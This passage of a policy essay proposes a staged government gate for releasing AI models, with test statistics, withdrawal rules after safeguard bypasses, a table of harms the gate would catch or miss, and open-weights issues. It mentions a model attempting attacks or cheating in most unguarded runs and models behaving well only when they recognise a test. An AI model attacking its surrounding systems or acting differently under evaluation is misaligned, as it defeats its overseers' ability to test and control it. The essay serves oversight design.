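The rule of three sets the number of tasks in the first stage. If the model attempts no attacks in 3,000 tasks, the agency can be 95% confident that it would attempt an attack in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar tasks. GPT-5.6 tried to cheat in this way in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, so it would have failed almost immediately.

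With 4 successes in 1,000 disguised requests, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.9%. Safeguards that fail once in 500 requests would pass the test about 95% of the time, and those that fail once in 100 would pass only about 3% of the time. But a developer with the weaker safeguards would have about a 26% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the agency should allow a retest only after a real change to the safeguards, and count the earlier results. The agency also needs the hired testers, because attackers will invent methods that the 1,000 requests do not include.

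The agency must decide within a week of each stage's end, so a model that passes everything would reach all customers within 11 weeks. If the agency misses a deadline and has recorded no failed test, the developer may go ahead. This risk is tolerable because the developer can still withdraw the model. A failed test blocks the model with no time limit. Updates would need a shorter route, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks. An update that scores no higher on the agency's hacking tests than the model it replaces could start at limited public access after passing the earlier safeguard tests again.

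Under the withdrawal rule, the model goes back one stage if someone finds a bypass that enables a serious attack beyond what existing public models can do, and the developer fails to block it within 72 hours. The agency may suspend access during those hours while it compares the attack with what public models can do, but it must then publish its reasons or restore the model. Under this rule, Fable 5 would have been offline for at most three days in June, because much weaker models could reproduce the attack that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated.

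A rule that compares a model with its rivals permits increasingly dangerous bypasses as the available models improve, even if nobody has decided that those bypasses are acceptable. The agency should therefore also report the absolute danger, as Anthropic promises to do in its risk reports.

Such a gate would catch some harms much better than others:

| Harm | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A model often attacks the systems around it | Caught during internal use, if the tasks are realistic |
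| Skilled people can easily bypass the safeguards | Caught during trusted access |
| Safeguards obstruct legitimate work | Caught during limited public access |
| A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Could be missed |
| One customer in ten million causes a disaster | Probably missed until after general release |
| An outsider steals an approved user's access | Missed, unless separate security checks find it |
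| A model finds a dangerous weakness in cryptography during internal use | Not prevented, though isolation could limit who learns of it |
| Jobs or public debate slowly change | Missed |

The gate would also have to apply to every developer with a comparable model, or criminals could use a rival's product during the 11 weeks.

### Open weights leave no later gate

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the agency has to make the whole decision beforehand, because the rules on withdrawal and 72-hour repairs would have no effect on downloaded copies. Monthly tests could reveal a new danger in those copies but not remove it.

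Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, so how often those safeguards fail matters little, and the agency should test a copy without them. Skilled testers should also retrain that copy for hacking, give it the best available tools and allow it many attempts. The pass mark should leave room for future tools, since people may use the weights for years. It should also account for what other downloadable models can already do, because withholding one more similar model would protect few people.

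A developer can still begin with hosted access and publish the weights later. Months of hosted use might reveal faults and give defenders time to repair software, as Z.ai's two weeks with security partners did on a smaller scale. But good results from hosted use would show only how the model behaved with safeguards and developer monitoring. The agency would need separate evidence of how the model behaves without them, and would have to be willing to refuse publication permanently.
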